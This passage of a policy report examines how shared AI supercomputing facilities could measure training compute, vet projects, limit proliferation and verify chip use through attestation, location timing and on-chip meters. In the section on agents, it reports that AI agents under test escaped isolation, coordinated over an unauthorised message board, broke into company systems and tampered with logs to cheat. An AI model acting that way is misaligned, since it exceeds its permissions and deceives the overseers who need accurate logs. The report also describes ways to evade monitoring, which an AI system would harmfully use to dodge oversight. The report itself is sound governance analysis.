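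If a developer at the example site waited until it crossed 10²⁵ FLOP and then took the full two weeks to notify the Commission, it would have performed almost 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the time it reported. A developer with a firm plan has to report sooner, because it already knows that the model will cross the threshold. Erben and colleagues suggest a first notice once the developer has committed the chips, which is usually a few days to four weeks before training. They suggest a fuller report when training ends and another when the model is final. The first notice would state the number and type of chips, expected utilisation and planned duration. A facility could collect all the details for the first notice when it allocates the computing time.

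### What the operator's records show

An operator's billing records contain most of the numbers for the formula, since they show which chips a customer had and for how many hours. Multiplying those chip-hours by the chips' peak rate gives the most that the customer could have computed. If that total is below the threshold, the operator doesn't need to check the customer any further for size.

Network records help show whether chips were working together. Heavy, regular traffic between two groups of chips suggests that they were training the same model, while groups that could not exchange data probably were not. Traffic in and out of the building can indicate whether machines elsewhere took part. According to Heim and colleagues, a large first-stage training run would typically use tens of thousands of accelerators at a fairly constant rate and exchange little data with the internet. Six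 commercial providers told them that companies often already collect this sort of information to improve their services.

Power use rises sharply when a chip starts work, but it is not proportional to the number of operations. It also does not show whether the work is AI or something else, such as a climate simulation. Ansari notes that no published study gives the false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use alone.

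The records are less accurate when users share chips, because current tools can't separate the utilisation of two programs on one GPU. Erben and colleagues would therefore count all the work at the peak rate for the shortest number format in use. This probably overstates the total, which is the safer error when checking a run against a threshold. They also advise against demanding every chip's log, because some hardware fails about every half hour in a cluster of 100,000 chips, and averages for the whole run would be easier to check.

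### What the 95% classifier recognised

Several proposals for monitoring AI computing cite a program that could identify what a chip was doing with 95% accuracy. Ansari describes it as identifying AI training, but the experiments behind the figure tested something narrower.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) supplied the data in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*. They ran common neural networks on a university cluster with 448 Nvidia V100 GPUs, an older type of accelerator, and labelled 3,430 jobs by hand. The jobs covered ten families of image, language and graph models, divided into 26 classes. The program used seven readings from each GPU, including utilisation, memory use, temperature and power. In their published tests, one minute from the middle of a job was generally more informative than the first minute, perhaps because all the models begin by loading data.

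In *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques*, Weiss, McDonald and colleagues (2022) then divided the whole of each recording into 100 or 1,000 sections and calculated the average or the variation of the readings in each. Their best programs identified the right kind of network at least 95% of the time, compared with 90% for the best program that used only a short stretch of each recording.

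All 3,430 jobs were deep learning, so the programs learned to distinguish neural networks from one another but never had to distinguish AI from other computing. The researchers had run all the jobs themselves on a single cluster. The result may also be somewhat inflated. Many jobs used several GPUs, and Weiss and colleagues split the data by GPU recording, apparently without keeping all the recordings from one job together. The program could therefore have been trained on one GPU's recording and tested on a nearly identical one from the same job.

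The work is still encouraging, because telling two image models apart looks harder than telling a month-long training run from a weather forecast. But a frontier run uses far more chips, and of a different kind, and the user may be trying to disguise it. Ansari found no systematic test of classifiers against users who disguise AI training as other work. Even with a 5% error rate, a centre that classified 1,000 jobs a year would get about 50 wrong.

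Heim and colleagues suggest using a classifier only to check what customers have declared. The operator would first select jobs large enough to matter, compare each with its declaration, and send doubtful cases to a person. At a shared facility, that person could ask the team to explain its code, which a commercial provider would be more reluctant to do.

### Auditing what each customer received

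Avellar and Grunewald propose "compute provisioning audits", which would check how much computing a cloud company has supplied to each customer. The audits are designed for use if the United States limits how much compute foreign providers may sell to certain customers. The provider would gather its allocation logs and bills, apply the formula to every job, and add up the results for each customer. It would compare the totals with the accelerator-hours it had billed and report twice a year to the Bureau of Industry and Security or an accredited auditor. If it had not measured utilisation, it would assume a standard value or estimate utilisation from power use.

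They rate the method "Medium" for effectiveness and describe it as relatively invasive, so they would limit it to large customers in high-risk countries. A shared facility could audit everyone, because its members already need accurate accounts to divide the computing time fairly.

An audit of bills would miss a training run that nobody was billed for. At the example site, a 10²⁵-operation training run takes about 6.9 million accelerator-hours, or 1.6% of what 100,000 chips can provide in six months. An operator or host state could record those hours as maintenance or idle time. Auditors would have to account for every hour of every chip, billed or not, using evidence that the operator could not edit. Counters on the chips might one day provide that evidence.

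Reporting twice a year is also too infrequent, because a 10²⁶-operation run could finish five months before the next report. The facility should send its accounts to the other members while a run is under way, and the audit should later check whether the facility reported honestly.

### Adding up projects, sites and national shares

A team can train a model in several stages, saving the weights after each and loading them for the next. If three member states each gave the same team 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP from their national shares, no single allocation would exceed the EU's threshold, but the model's total of 1.2 × 10²⁵ would. This need not be evasion, since researchers routinely combine grants, and a team using a EuroHPC machine can draw on both the European and the national share.

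The same thing can happen across sites, so Avellar and Grunewald, like Egan and Heim, want cloud companies to share information. Heim and colleagues would look at the computing speed available to a customer as well as the total computing used, because a customer with enough chips to reach the threshold quickly may leave before reaching it and continue elsewhere.

The simplest remedy is to record computing use by model as well as by project. Every saved set of weights would carry a running total, and any team that continued the training would add to it, whoever had paid for the computing time. Members could share the totals without disclosing code or data. A team could still rename the weights or claim to have started from scratch, so reviewers would sometimes need to compare the files.

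Some rules for counting total training compute are a matter of choice. If a developer combines ten models, each trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, the result could count as 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP. Erben and colleagues would normally count only the largest component. They argue that combining models mostly draws on abilities the models already have, but concede that a developer could hide compute this way. Adding up the components seems safer for a facility concerned with proliferation, and a team that thinks the sum is misleading can explain why.

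Models first trained elsewhere raise a similar question. According to Pinsent Masons, EU guidelines set a separate test for companies that modify existing models, at a third of the systemic-risk threshold, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The example site could perform that much computation in 23 hours. A team that retrained Llama 3.1 405B there for half a day would stay below that figure, although the finished model would have taken almost 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total to train. The running total would flag the project from its first hour.

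### Compute as a measure of danger

Training compute is easier to measure than the danger a model poses, and the relation between the two keeps changing. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year. That figure partly reflects cheaper chips and cheaper ways to run models, so it does not translate directly into training FLOP. But even if the compute needed to train a model of given ability fell only threefold a year, an ability that took 10²⁶ FLOP would take less than 10²⁵ just over two years later.

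Reinforcement learning has made a model's abilities depend less on the first stage of training. The model attempts many tasks, and software adjusts its weights to favour successful attempts. Erben and colleagues warn that thresholds would become ineffective if developers could keep reusing one base model and improve it greatly with little extra compute, though in 2025 they saw no sign of this. Much of reinforcement learning consists of the model generating answers, so to an operator it may look partly like ordinary use of a finished model.

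In distillation, a student model learns from a teacher already trained elsewhere, which may have taken a hundred times as much compute. According to Technology's Legal Edge, the EU guidelines treat smaller variants of a large model as general-purpose models if the larger one qualified. Erben and colleagues would count the compute a fixed teacher uses to produce its answers, but not the compute used to train it. If another company runs the teacher and sells access to it, the records of the facility training the student will include neither.

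A developer can also get better results from a finished model by giving it more computing time for each answer. *Beyond Training* found that neither the EU threshold nor the old US one imposed any duty on this use of computing, known as inference. A user could download a capable model and run thousands of copies on a shared machine without training anything. The operator would notice the chip-hours, but a rule that covered only training would not require a report.

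Finally, some sensitive models take relatively little compute to train. ESM3, a biological model, was trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU threshold. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could still designate it as a model with systemic risk, under its power to act on capabilities and impact. The example site could perform a training run of that size in about seven hours.

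Defenders of thresholds accept much of this. Heim and Koessler (2024), in an earlier paper also called *Training Compute Thresholds*, want regulators to use thresholds to find models that may be risky, then test those models to determine which precautions the developer must take. Compute is useful as a first filter because developers know the figure roughly before training begins, outsiders can check it without reading the code, and the great majority of researchers are spared any paperwork. A capability test can't be run until the model has been trained.

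Erben and colleagues add that developers have tended to use efficiency gains to train larger models instead of using less compute. The most capable new models should then still be among the largest, and a threshold that rises with model size will still cover them. This is a good argument if the aim is to learn early what the next generation of models can do. It is weaker if the aim is to limit proliferation, because a state or group that wants a dangerous ability does not need the best model. A model that matches the leaders of two years earlier may be enough, and by then it takes much less compute to train.

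A shared facility therefore needs a lower reporting threshold than a regulator of the whole market, and some criteria that do not depend on a project's size. It could ask for a short report on any project expected to use more than 10²⁴ FLOP, whether for training or inference, and on smaller projects that use biological data or start from a capable model's weights. Someone would have to read the reports, but they would take little work to produce because the facility already counts the chip-hours.

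## Proposals for a CERN for AI and the risk of proliferation, 2023 to 2026

On today's shared supercomputers, each team brings its own project and usually keeps the results. Since 2023, several groups have proposed a joint institution that would train frontier models itself. Its members would own the weights together, so they would have to agree on who may use, copy or publish them.

No government has founded a CERN for AI. The European Commission has described its gigafactories as "akin to a CERN for AI", but Hoos and Irgens, who help run an association of European AI laboratories, reject the comparison. They want a treaty organisation with stable public funding and one main site. Chatham House, a British policy institute, discusses a more modest body that would study the safety of models built by companies.

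### The European blueprint

The most detailed plan comes from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. In 2024 Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, in *CERN for AI*, put the cost at €30–35 billion over three years. Their itemised estimate comes to €31.5 billion:

- €13 billion for 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 "superchips"
- €5 billion for the networks between them
- €6.5 billion for buildings and cooling
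- €4.5 billion for 3,000 staff
- €2.5 billion for energy and other running costs

Each superchip contains two accelerators, and the order would equal roughly a million H100s on one to five campuses. The plan was to match the leading companies by 2026, but Colossus 2 alone now has slightly more computing power than the order would provide.

*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) proposes that countries of the EU and the wider European Economic Area found the institution with trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. A programme director would fund some research outside the institution through grants to universities and companies across Europe. In-house teams would do the sensitive work, and work that needs long, close cooperation, such as building a very large model. Programmes would last five to seven years.

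A board with one political representative from each country would govern the institution. Votes would depend partly on each country's contribution, and major decisions would need a large majority. The board would appoint the executive director and approve important decisions on scaling up or releasing models, but would stay out of daily management. Petropoulos and colleagues worry that governments with more influence over funding would favour their own industries. Two panels of independent experts would advise the board, one on the institution's mission and the other on scaling, release and security. Companies could also give advice but would have no vote.

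The institution could also rent out spare computing power, and would then need to check its customers as a commercial provider does.

### One leading project, or only one

Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, makes a more ambitious proposal in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*. He wants countries and companies to combine their most advanced civilian AI work in a project that would eventually lead the world. The partners would begin with highly secure chips and data centres, then work out how to keep advanced models safe. They would pool computing power and training secrets to build more capable models only after those two steps.

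Participants could join in small steps. One company might commit 1% of its computing power, a second might match it, and the first might then raise its share to 3%. Brundage would divide the training secrets among teams so that no single leaker could reveal them all. He wants security good enough that model weights could leave only after a visible series of decisions involving many people. The project would let outsiders use its best model remotely, perhaps with limits, and would send weaker models to secure data centres elsewhere or publish them.

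*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes a closed project at one secure facility, with a global moratorium on training models above a set amount of compute anywhere else. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.) *Taking control* (2023) adds an isolated network, security clearances and strict access rules. The consortium would hire researchers from around the world and share the benefits of safe systems globally.

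A single site is easier to guard than many, but the ban on large training runs elsewhere would be very hard to enforce. Someone would have to find and stop these runs in every country, and *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* describes accelerators as untracked and on sale to most companies. As training became more efficient, governments would also have to lower the computing limit and monitor smaller and smaller machines.

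### The case that sharing spreads capability

A multinational project may have more insiders than a national one, more governments with a claim to the weights and more pressure to publish.

The risk of a leak grows with the number of people who can reach the weights. Suppose each person with access had a one in 10,000 chance of leaking them in a given year. With 3,000 such people, the chance of at least one leak would be about 26% a year. With 100, it would be about 1%. These figures are only illustrative, because nobody knows the real probability and a government might recruit several people at once. A multinational project could employ thousands of people and still give very few of them access.

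Members' claims to the models are harder to limit. Petropoulos and colleagues would give full members access to the institution's most sensitive models. If every country in the European Economic Area joined, along with Britain, Switzerland and Canada, there would be 33 full members. If each received a copy, the weights would be only as safe as the least secure of 33 national data centres. Juijn and colleagues would require governments to meet strict cybersecurity standards before receiving sensitive research. Those standards would protect against theft but would not stop a government from misusing its own copy.

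The institution could instead keep the weights and let members use the model remotely. But the host state could cut the others off in a crisis, which gives them a good reason to demand copies. Running the model at two or three jointly guarded sites in different countries would reduce this fear without giving every member a copy.

Reddel and Pataki suggest in *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* that members could hold shares and receive dividends from commercial models. Members would then get a return without holding a copy of the weights, but the institution would also have a reason to sell access more widely.

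Pressure to publish would come partly from the institution's purpose. Petropoulos and colleagues want it to start by publishing its models so that small firms can build on them. Hoos and Irgens see it as a strength of CERN that scientists take home what they have learned, though in frontier AI this is a proliferation risk. But private companies also publish weights, as Meta did with Llama 3.1, and publishing a model adds little danger if equally capable ones are already public.

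A body that trains no models of its own could still spread companies' models. Chatham House reports a concern that outside researchers may need to copy a company's model to design good tests, and that copying could spread the model before anyone has tested it properly.

### The case that sharing contains it

Brundage argues that developers with close rivals can't slow down for safety without falling behind. A joint project far ahead of everyone else could take its time, and a small, careless competitor would have little chance of catching up. This approach works only if the joint project replaces some of its rivals. The European plan would add another rival, since its purpose is to make Europe competitive. It would also be unlikely to get far ahead, with about €25 billion for data centres over three years. Petropoulos and colleagues note that Microsoft planned to spend $80 billion on infrastructure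 in 2025 alone.

Brundage's project could reduce the number of rivals, but only if the United States joined early and China joined eventually. He acknowledges how little the two countries trust each other and accepts the comparison with the Baruch Plan, a failed American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control. He is more hopeful about AI because it was developed by companies rather than armies, and because a few firms control essential parts of the chip supply. For example, only the Dutch company ASML makes one of the machines needed to produce advanced chips. These facts suggest that an agreement could be enforced, but they give China little reason to sign one.

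A large lead would also not help if a weaker model could already assist with, for example, making a biological weapon. Brundage can't rule this out, but hopes the project's own models would help with defence.

Brundage also argues that the participants would watch each other. Experts from competing companies would test one another's models, and staff could expose leaders who lied about who had access. But dividing the secrets between teams would limit what each person could see, and he concedes that too much division could make it impossible for outsiders to trust the project. The members could reduce this conflict by giving inspectors records that show every run, who ordered it and where the weights went. Inspectors can check most of this without learning how the training methods work.

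Common rules would need penalties. Petropoulos and colleagues would let the institution suspend a member's vote, restrict its access and, in extreme cases, expel it for passing on technology without permission. An expelled member would keep anything it had already copied, so the strength of the threat would depend on how much the member wanted the project's next model. Expulsion would therefore be a stronger threat if the project led the world than if it lagged behind AI companies.

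A shared project therefore seems likely to limit the spread of AI capability only if it replaces rival projects and keeps its model weights on machines it controls. A regional project that added to the competition and gave its members copies of the weights would probably spread capability, though governments might still want one for economic reasons or for safety research.

### Open and closed tiers

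Neither the European plan nor Brundage's would keep everything secret. The European plan would put most work in a lower tier open to outside partners. An upper tier would hold models that exceeded set risk levels, some defensive work and a unit that assessed threats from AI. Partial members could use only the lower tier. Juijn and colleagues say new countries might also have to meet rule-of-law standards before entering the upper tier.

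They base the protection on five security levels from RAND, an American think tank:

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Attacker's rough budget | Proposed use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | $1,000 | European lower tier |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | $10,000 | European lower tier |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | $1 million | European upper tier, including weights |
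| 4 | Leading state hackers in ordinary operations | $10 million | European upper tier, including staff checks |
| 5 | Leading state hackers in top-priority operations | $1 billion | Brundage's project, before it pools its work on capabilities |

Juijn and colleagues expected a multi-billion-euro project to face attackers with budgets of $1 million to $10 million. This estimate seems too low, because developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so a state could spend far more than $10 million on stealing one and still save money. They accept that the upper tier may later need level 5, but the weights might already have been stolen by then. Brundage's order is safer, though it would delay the first large model.

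Petropoulos and colleagues would have the institution's management assign each programme to a tier. First, a new programme director would spend three months developing a plan with independent experts, who would recommend whether to approve it. Leaving the decision to management is quick and spares governments from voting on every project. But the executive director could dismiss the other managers, including the head of security, and all of them would want programmes to start. The member states would receive only quarterly reports.

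It would be safer to let the security staff move a project to the upper tier immediately, but require the expert board's consent to move it back down. An unnecessary restriction delays work, but nobody can recall a model once it is published. Each restriction should also have a written reason and an expiry date, because secrecy can hide failure and can favour the countries whose researchers already have access. Petropoulos and colleagues want the institution to be able to end a programme that hides information without a clear security reason.

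Under these proposals, the institution would also control release according to a model's risk. It would publish its less dangerous models, license the weights of riskier ones to qualified companies in return for funding, and keep the weights of models that raised extreme security concerns, which customers could use only remotely. Licensing is the weak part of this scheme, because someone could steal the weights from any licensee, and the institution would earn more by adding licensees. If a model is too dangerous to publish, the institution should normally keep the weights and offer only remote use.

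### When a defensive project produces a weapon

When a programme starts, reviewers use a description of its aims to decide who may do the work and how secretly. This is a form of purpose-based vetting, and two events at American companies in 2026 are useful tests of it.

On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Researchers at the two companies had found them separately while testing unreleased models. The companies say the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, have always existed and are not an immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses do not affect the US government's newer "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics.

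The companies reported the findings to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

The companies were deliberately testing what their models could do in cryptography. Their purpose was defensive, and a review committee would have had good reason to approve the work, but the results could still help an attacker. Reviewers would have even less warning if such a result came from a project in pure mathematics. They also could not simply close the whole field, since Anthropic has openly published other work on cryptography that it says is unrelated to the weaknesses.

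A project's tier therefore has to be able to change during the work. Petropoulos and colleagues partly provide for this with a plan to tighten clearances, vetting and control when models pass set levels of ability. Securing the model weights does not contain a mathematical method, which can fit in a short document or a researcher's memory, so the rules would also have to cover findings.

The members would also have to decide whom to tell about a weakness. Anthropic and OpenAI consulted one government, but a shared facility might have ten member governments, each with an intelligence service that might want to use the weakness before anyone fixed it. The threat-assessment unit that Juijn and colleagues propose could receive such findings and coordinate their disclosure. It should inform all the members and the people who can repair the affected systems at the same time, and set a deadline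 for the repairs.

Fixing the weaknesses would be better than keeping them secret for long. Two companies found weaknesses separately, though possibly not the same ones, so others may find them too. Anthropic and OpenAI argue that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Both plan to move their own systems to the newer standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

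### When approved users run agents

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack computer systems. It describes this as routine testing of an internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol. The models ran as agents, programs that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. The agents were supposed to be isolated from the internet, and staff had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The agents escaped this isolation and broke into OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI says the agents' actions were unintended and resulted from their attempts to solve the test.

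Two staff members of METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour with a contractor from the safety group Redwood Research. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, reports that about 1,200 agents in separate test environments were involved between 7 and 13 July. Some also tried to tamper with logs to cheat on the test. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, report that about 700 took part in the attack.

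OpenAI was running its own approved test for a legitimate purpose, and the agents did things nobody had asked for, so vetting the people would not have prevented this. At a shared facility, agents in separate environments might belong to different countries or different security tiers. The barriers between tiers would have to stop software running inside the facility as well as people trying to log in.

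The facility could assign every agent its own identity and a responsible human, and limit its access to what its task required. It should store logs where agents can't alter them. OpenAI says the monitoring it uses for its products would have flagged the activity as unsafe. That is a good reason to keep independent monitoring running during tests, even when researchers have to turn off a model's own safeguards.

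The incident also weakens the argument that people working together will notice misuse in time. Jackson and Ford report that an OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board in late May, about six weeks before the attack. In *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, Sabin (2026) also reports that the company failed to act on several warnings. Observers from other member states might have seen the same signs and missed their importance. Such observers would be more useful if they could pause a project while someone investigated.

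Investigators also need to be independent of the organisation they are investigating. According to Greenblatt, OpenAI decided what period counted as part of the incident. Members of a shared facility could agree in advance that outside investigators would choose the period and see the complete logs.

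## Verification through the hardware, 2023 to 2026

Investigators who work from a facility's logs must trust whoever kept them. Since 2023, researchers have published proposals for collecting evidence from the chips themselves, or from sealed equipment beside them, so that an operator could not secretly alter it.

Ansari grades 20 mechanisms on a four-step scale. Some are already in use ("currently deployable"), and some need engineering work but no new science ("near-term"). Others look plausible but have no working prototype ("requires R&D") or are only ideas ("speculative"). The 20 include billing records, identity checks and export controls, but the table covers only those that rely on the chip or a device next to it. The ratings are from April 2026.

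| Mechanism | What it is meant to show | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | Which chip is answering, and what software it runs | Near-term on commercial chips, requires R&D to withstand a state |
| Location check | That a chip is within some distance of a known server | Near-term in software, requires R&D in tamper-resistant hardware |
| On-chip metering | How many operations a chip has performed | Requires R&D |
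| Guarantee processor | That a chip has kept to agreed rules | Requires R&D |
| Proof of training | That a declared run really produced a given model | Requires R&D |
| Joint approval | That every required party has agreed to a run | Speculative |

### Attestation

Nvidia's H100 chip can already attest, which means it can provide signed evidence of which control software it is running. Nvidia fixes a secret key in each chip at the factory. When the chip starts, it checks the signature on its control software. A verifier, the person or agency doing the checking, then sends the chip a random number. The chip returns that number with a digital fingerprint of its software, both signed with its key. The verifier confirms that the signature belongs to a genuine chip and that the fingerprint matches an approved version. Because the number is new each time, an operator cannot reuse an old reply.

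A valid attestation reply proves that a real chip running approved software answered a moment ago. This check would have helped detect the dummy servers in the alleged Super Micro smuggling scheme. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that inspectors first screen chips by serial number, then confirm them by attestation while powered on. A shared facility could use attestation to check its whole inventory every hour without opening a rack.

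The reply does not show what the chip is computing. To show that, a developer could run its work in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner normally cannot read. In principle, the developer could then prove that it had run a certain safety test and got a certain result, or had left a forbidden dataset out of training, without handing over the model.

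Scale is one obstacle. Ansari, citing earlier work, reports that the H100's protected mode did not support jobs spread over several chips, such as a frontier run, and that Nvidia had suggested adding this support in its next generation. Older environments of this kind also have a poor record. Researchers have repeatedly found serious flaws in Intel's SGX, for example. Some of the cryptography is also built into the silicon, so if it fails, the owner may have to replace the hardware.

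### Timing a chip's reply

A chip that can attest can also show roughly where it is. A "landmark" server at a known place sends a challenge and times the signed reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and the signal has to go there and back, so the chip can be at most 150 kilometres away for each millisecond of delay.

Suppose a server in Frankfurt challenges a chip that should be in Jülich, about 190 kilometres away. The round trip would take about 1.9 milliseconds over a straight optical fibre, where light travels more slowly than in a vacuum. Detours and signing the reply would add more time. If the reply arrives after 4 milliseconds, the chip is within 600 kilometres of Frankfurt. It can't be in Shanghai, about 8,800 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 59 milliseconds.

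That circle also includes Paris and Prague. Servers in other cities would narrow the area, because the chip has to be inside every circle. The result is precise enough for an American official worried about chips reaching China, but of little use to a member state that suspects the host of moving 1,000 chips to a military site 50 kilometres away. To detect that, the members still need someone in the data hall.

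An owner can delay a chip's replies to hide its location, but this only makes the chip seem farther away. Avellar and Grunewald warn that unusually fast private links could make a chip seem closer than it is, and that anyone who takes over a landmark server could falsify the timings. A verifier who calculates with the speed of light, as above, avoids the problem of fast links but can only place the chip within a larger circle. Avellar and Grunewald also recommend a registry that ties each chip to a place, and many servers near countries with a high risk of diversion. None of this helps while a chip is in a crate, because it can't reply until somebody installs and connects it.

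The method is cheap compared with the sites it would check. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that it would cost under $1 million for the chips' software, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. Ansari estimates less than $1 million in total over several years, for several dozen servers. Both papers take their figures from Brass and Aarne, so it is unclear why they differ so much. Even $12.5 million a year is about 0.3% of the €4 billion that one large European gigafactory would cost, and one network of servers could check many sites.

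Engineers have built a rudimentary prototype on the H100. Alphabet reportedly uses something similar to track its own AI chips across its data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across several sites. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) says that Nvidia confirmed the tool could indicate which country chips were in, but that the company would not say whether it could prevent smuggling.

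Avellar and Grunewald add that Nvidia is developing a check based on communication delays to its own servers, and that it will reportedly appear first on Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100. Customers choose whether to install the software. A smuggler would not, but a shared facility could require it.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, introduced in the US Congress by Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga in May 2025, would make location checks compulsory for exported chips. Under the text filed with the House Rules Committee (2025) that August, the commerce secretary would have a year from enactment to require every covered chip to have a location verification mechanism before it is exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country.

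The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by voice vote on 26 March 2026, a week after the Super Micro indictment (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) listed it among three chip bills that senators planned to attach to the annual defence bill, which Congress always passes. Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for a group of chip bills on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). His approval was the last one needed to attach three of them, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The Chip Security Act is probably one of the three, but congressional leaders had not yet released the final text.

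Chip companies have fought the bill. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a former particle physicist who has designed chips, says Nvidia staff told him in technical discussions that the company could do the tracking. The staff put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when reporters asked. Independent experts had earlier told Reuters that much of the technology was already in Nvidia's chips.

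The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says that Nvidia has called location checks in software "technically feasible to develop". It also calls the trade associations' demand circular, because they want proof that the system works worldwide before anyone may deploy it worldwide. The prototype and Nvidia's own announcement make the word "infeasible" hard to defend, although the system is untested at a worldwide scale.

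The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law makes a stronger objection, arguing that compulsory location features would create new weaknesses in the chips and that allied countries using American technology would share them. Designers can limit this danger by keeping the part that answers challenges separate from the rest of the chip, as Avellar and Grunewald propose. The danger grows if the same channel can also switch the chip off. Foster told MIT Technology Review that he plans a stricter bill in 2027, under which an advanced chip would need a licence to operate and could not connect without one. Such a licence could let the United States stop a facility's chips, which a location check alone would not.

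The Chip Security Act may require much less than its title suggests. According to Newsroom America, the draft would accept site inspections, written assurances from the company or signals from the chip, so the Commerce Department could require only the assurances. If it chose signals and the final text kept the one-year deadline, chips exported from about the end of 2027 would need that feature. The EU wants its gigafactories open by mid-2028, so some of their first chips could arrive with it installed. The members would then have to ask who receives the signals, because if only Nvidia's servers do, a private American company will know more about the chip inventory than the governments that use it.

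### Counting operations on the chip

An on-chip counter that the operator could not reset would provide the most direct evidence of unbilled or undeclared work. It would count the operations used to run a finished model as well as those used in training.

The H100 already has counters for arithmetic operations, memory use, power and traffic with other chips. Engineers added them to find faults. The chip's control software can access them, so an operator might falsify the readings. Ansari considers the counters good enough for national rules where operators cooperate, but the weakest option against operators who don't.

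A design by Petrie would instead spread thousands of small security circuits across the chip. Each circuit would have an allowance that runs down as the chip works, and would block part of the chip when the allowance runs out unless an authority has sent a signed renewal. Ten thousand circuits of 40,000 transistors each would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. Ansari suspects that protecting the circuits properly against attack would make them larger.

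*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes using such counters to stop chips automatically after a fixed number of operations, but notes that such mechanisms are not ready. A single chip's count is also little guide to the size of a training run. In a run of 10²⁵ FLOP on 100,000 chips, each chip performs 10²⁰ operations. This takes 2.9 days at the rate assumed earlier for such a site, and a chip that spends three days on small student projects reaches about the same count. Measuring a run therefore also requires establishing which chips were working together.

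*Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by the UN Scientific Advisory Board's independent scientists, describes monitors that could be added to existing machines. They would measure power use and network traffic between chips, sign their readings, and show whether anyone had interfered with them. They would not reveal what the chips are calculating, but they need no new chip, and the members could choose the company that builds them. For the next few years, they look like a better investment for a shared facility than waiting for a meter inside the chip.

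Another proposal would prevent large training runs by limiting each of a chip's links to less than one gigabyte a second outside an approved group of chips. Ansari rates this as speculative and doubts that it would keep working, because developers are learning to train models with little communication between machines. In one run, the machines exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes. Models trained this way had reached 10 billion parameters, far below the frontier, but a monitor that detects only constant heavy traffic would already miss them.

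### Guarantee processors

A guarantee processor is a smaller processor in a sealed enclosure with the AI chip. Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through it. Petrie and colleagues propose a design called FlexHEG, in which the guarantee processor would check this traffic against rules that the parties have agreed on and keep a signed record.

Such a device could record fingerprints of the training data and maintain the running total of compute for each model, which a shared facility would otherwise have to keep by hand. If the record accounts for all of a chip's work, it might even prove that the chip was not used for a secret run. If someone broke into the enclosure, the processor would erase its keys and could permanently disable the chip.

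Operating licences could also enforce a vote. Petrie and colleagues suggest licences that need the approval of all, or a majority, of a chosen group of governments. Under majority rule at a facility with ten members, the host would need five others to approve a large run, and no single member could block one. Ansari knows of no prototype for joint approval of training runs and notes unsolved practical problems, such as what happens when a government that holds a key does not reply.

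A facility's scheduler could require signatures from several members before releasing a large block of computing time, even if the chips cannot yet enforce this themselves. An operator could tamper with the scheduler more easily than with a sealed processor, so resident staff from other members would have to compare the scheduler's records with the power and network readings.

A guarantee processor may slow a chip down because it handles all of the chip's traffic, and Ansari found no published estimate of how much. A flaw in the processor would also undermine every rule that depends on it. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is possible, but they expect early ones to compromise on security and on how complicated the rules can be. They say good physical protection could take several years.

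### Recomputing samples of a declared run

A developer could prove that its declaration of a training run is true by letting someone else repeat parts of the run. In "proof of learning", a method by Jia and colleagues, the developer saves the weights at intervals during training and records which data it used between saves. A verifier picks one saved set of weights, repeats the training steps with the same data, and compares the result with the next saved set.

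For example, suppose a developer divides a run of 10²⁵ FLOP into 1,000 equal stretches, and the verifier repeats 50 of them chosen at random. Repeating this 5% of the work would take the site with 100,000 chips about three and a half hours, and a separate cluster with 1,000 of the same chips about two weeks. The verifier would have a 93% chance of repeating at least one falsified stretch if the developer had falsified 50, but only a 5% chance if it had falsified one.

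Chips round numbers slightly differently depending on the order in which they add them, so an honest repeat of the computation may not match the original exactly. The verifier has to allow some difference, and a dishonest developer could try to hide something within it. Ansari notes that the existing methods rely on rules of thumb and that nobody has proved them secure.

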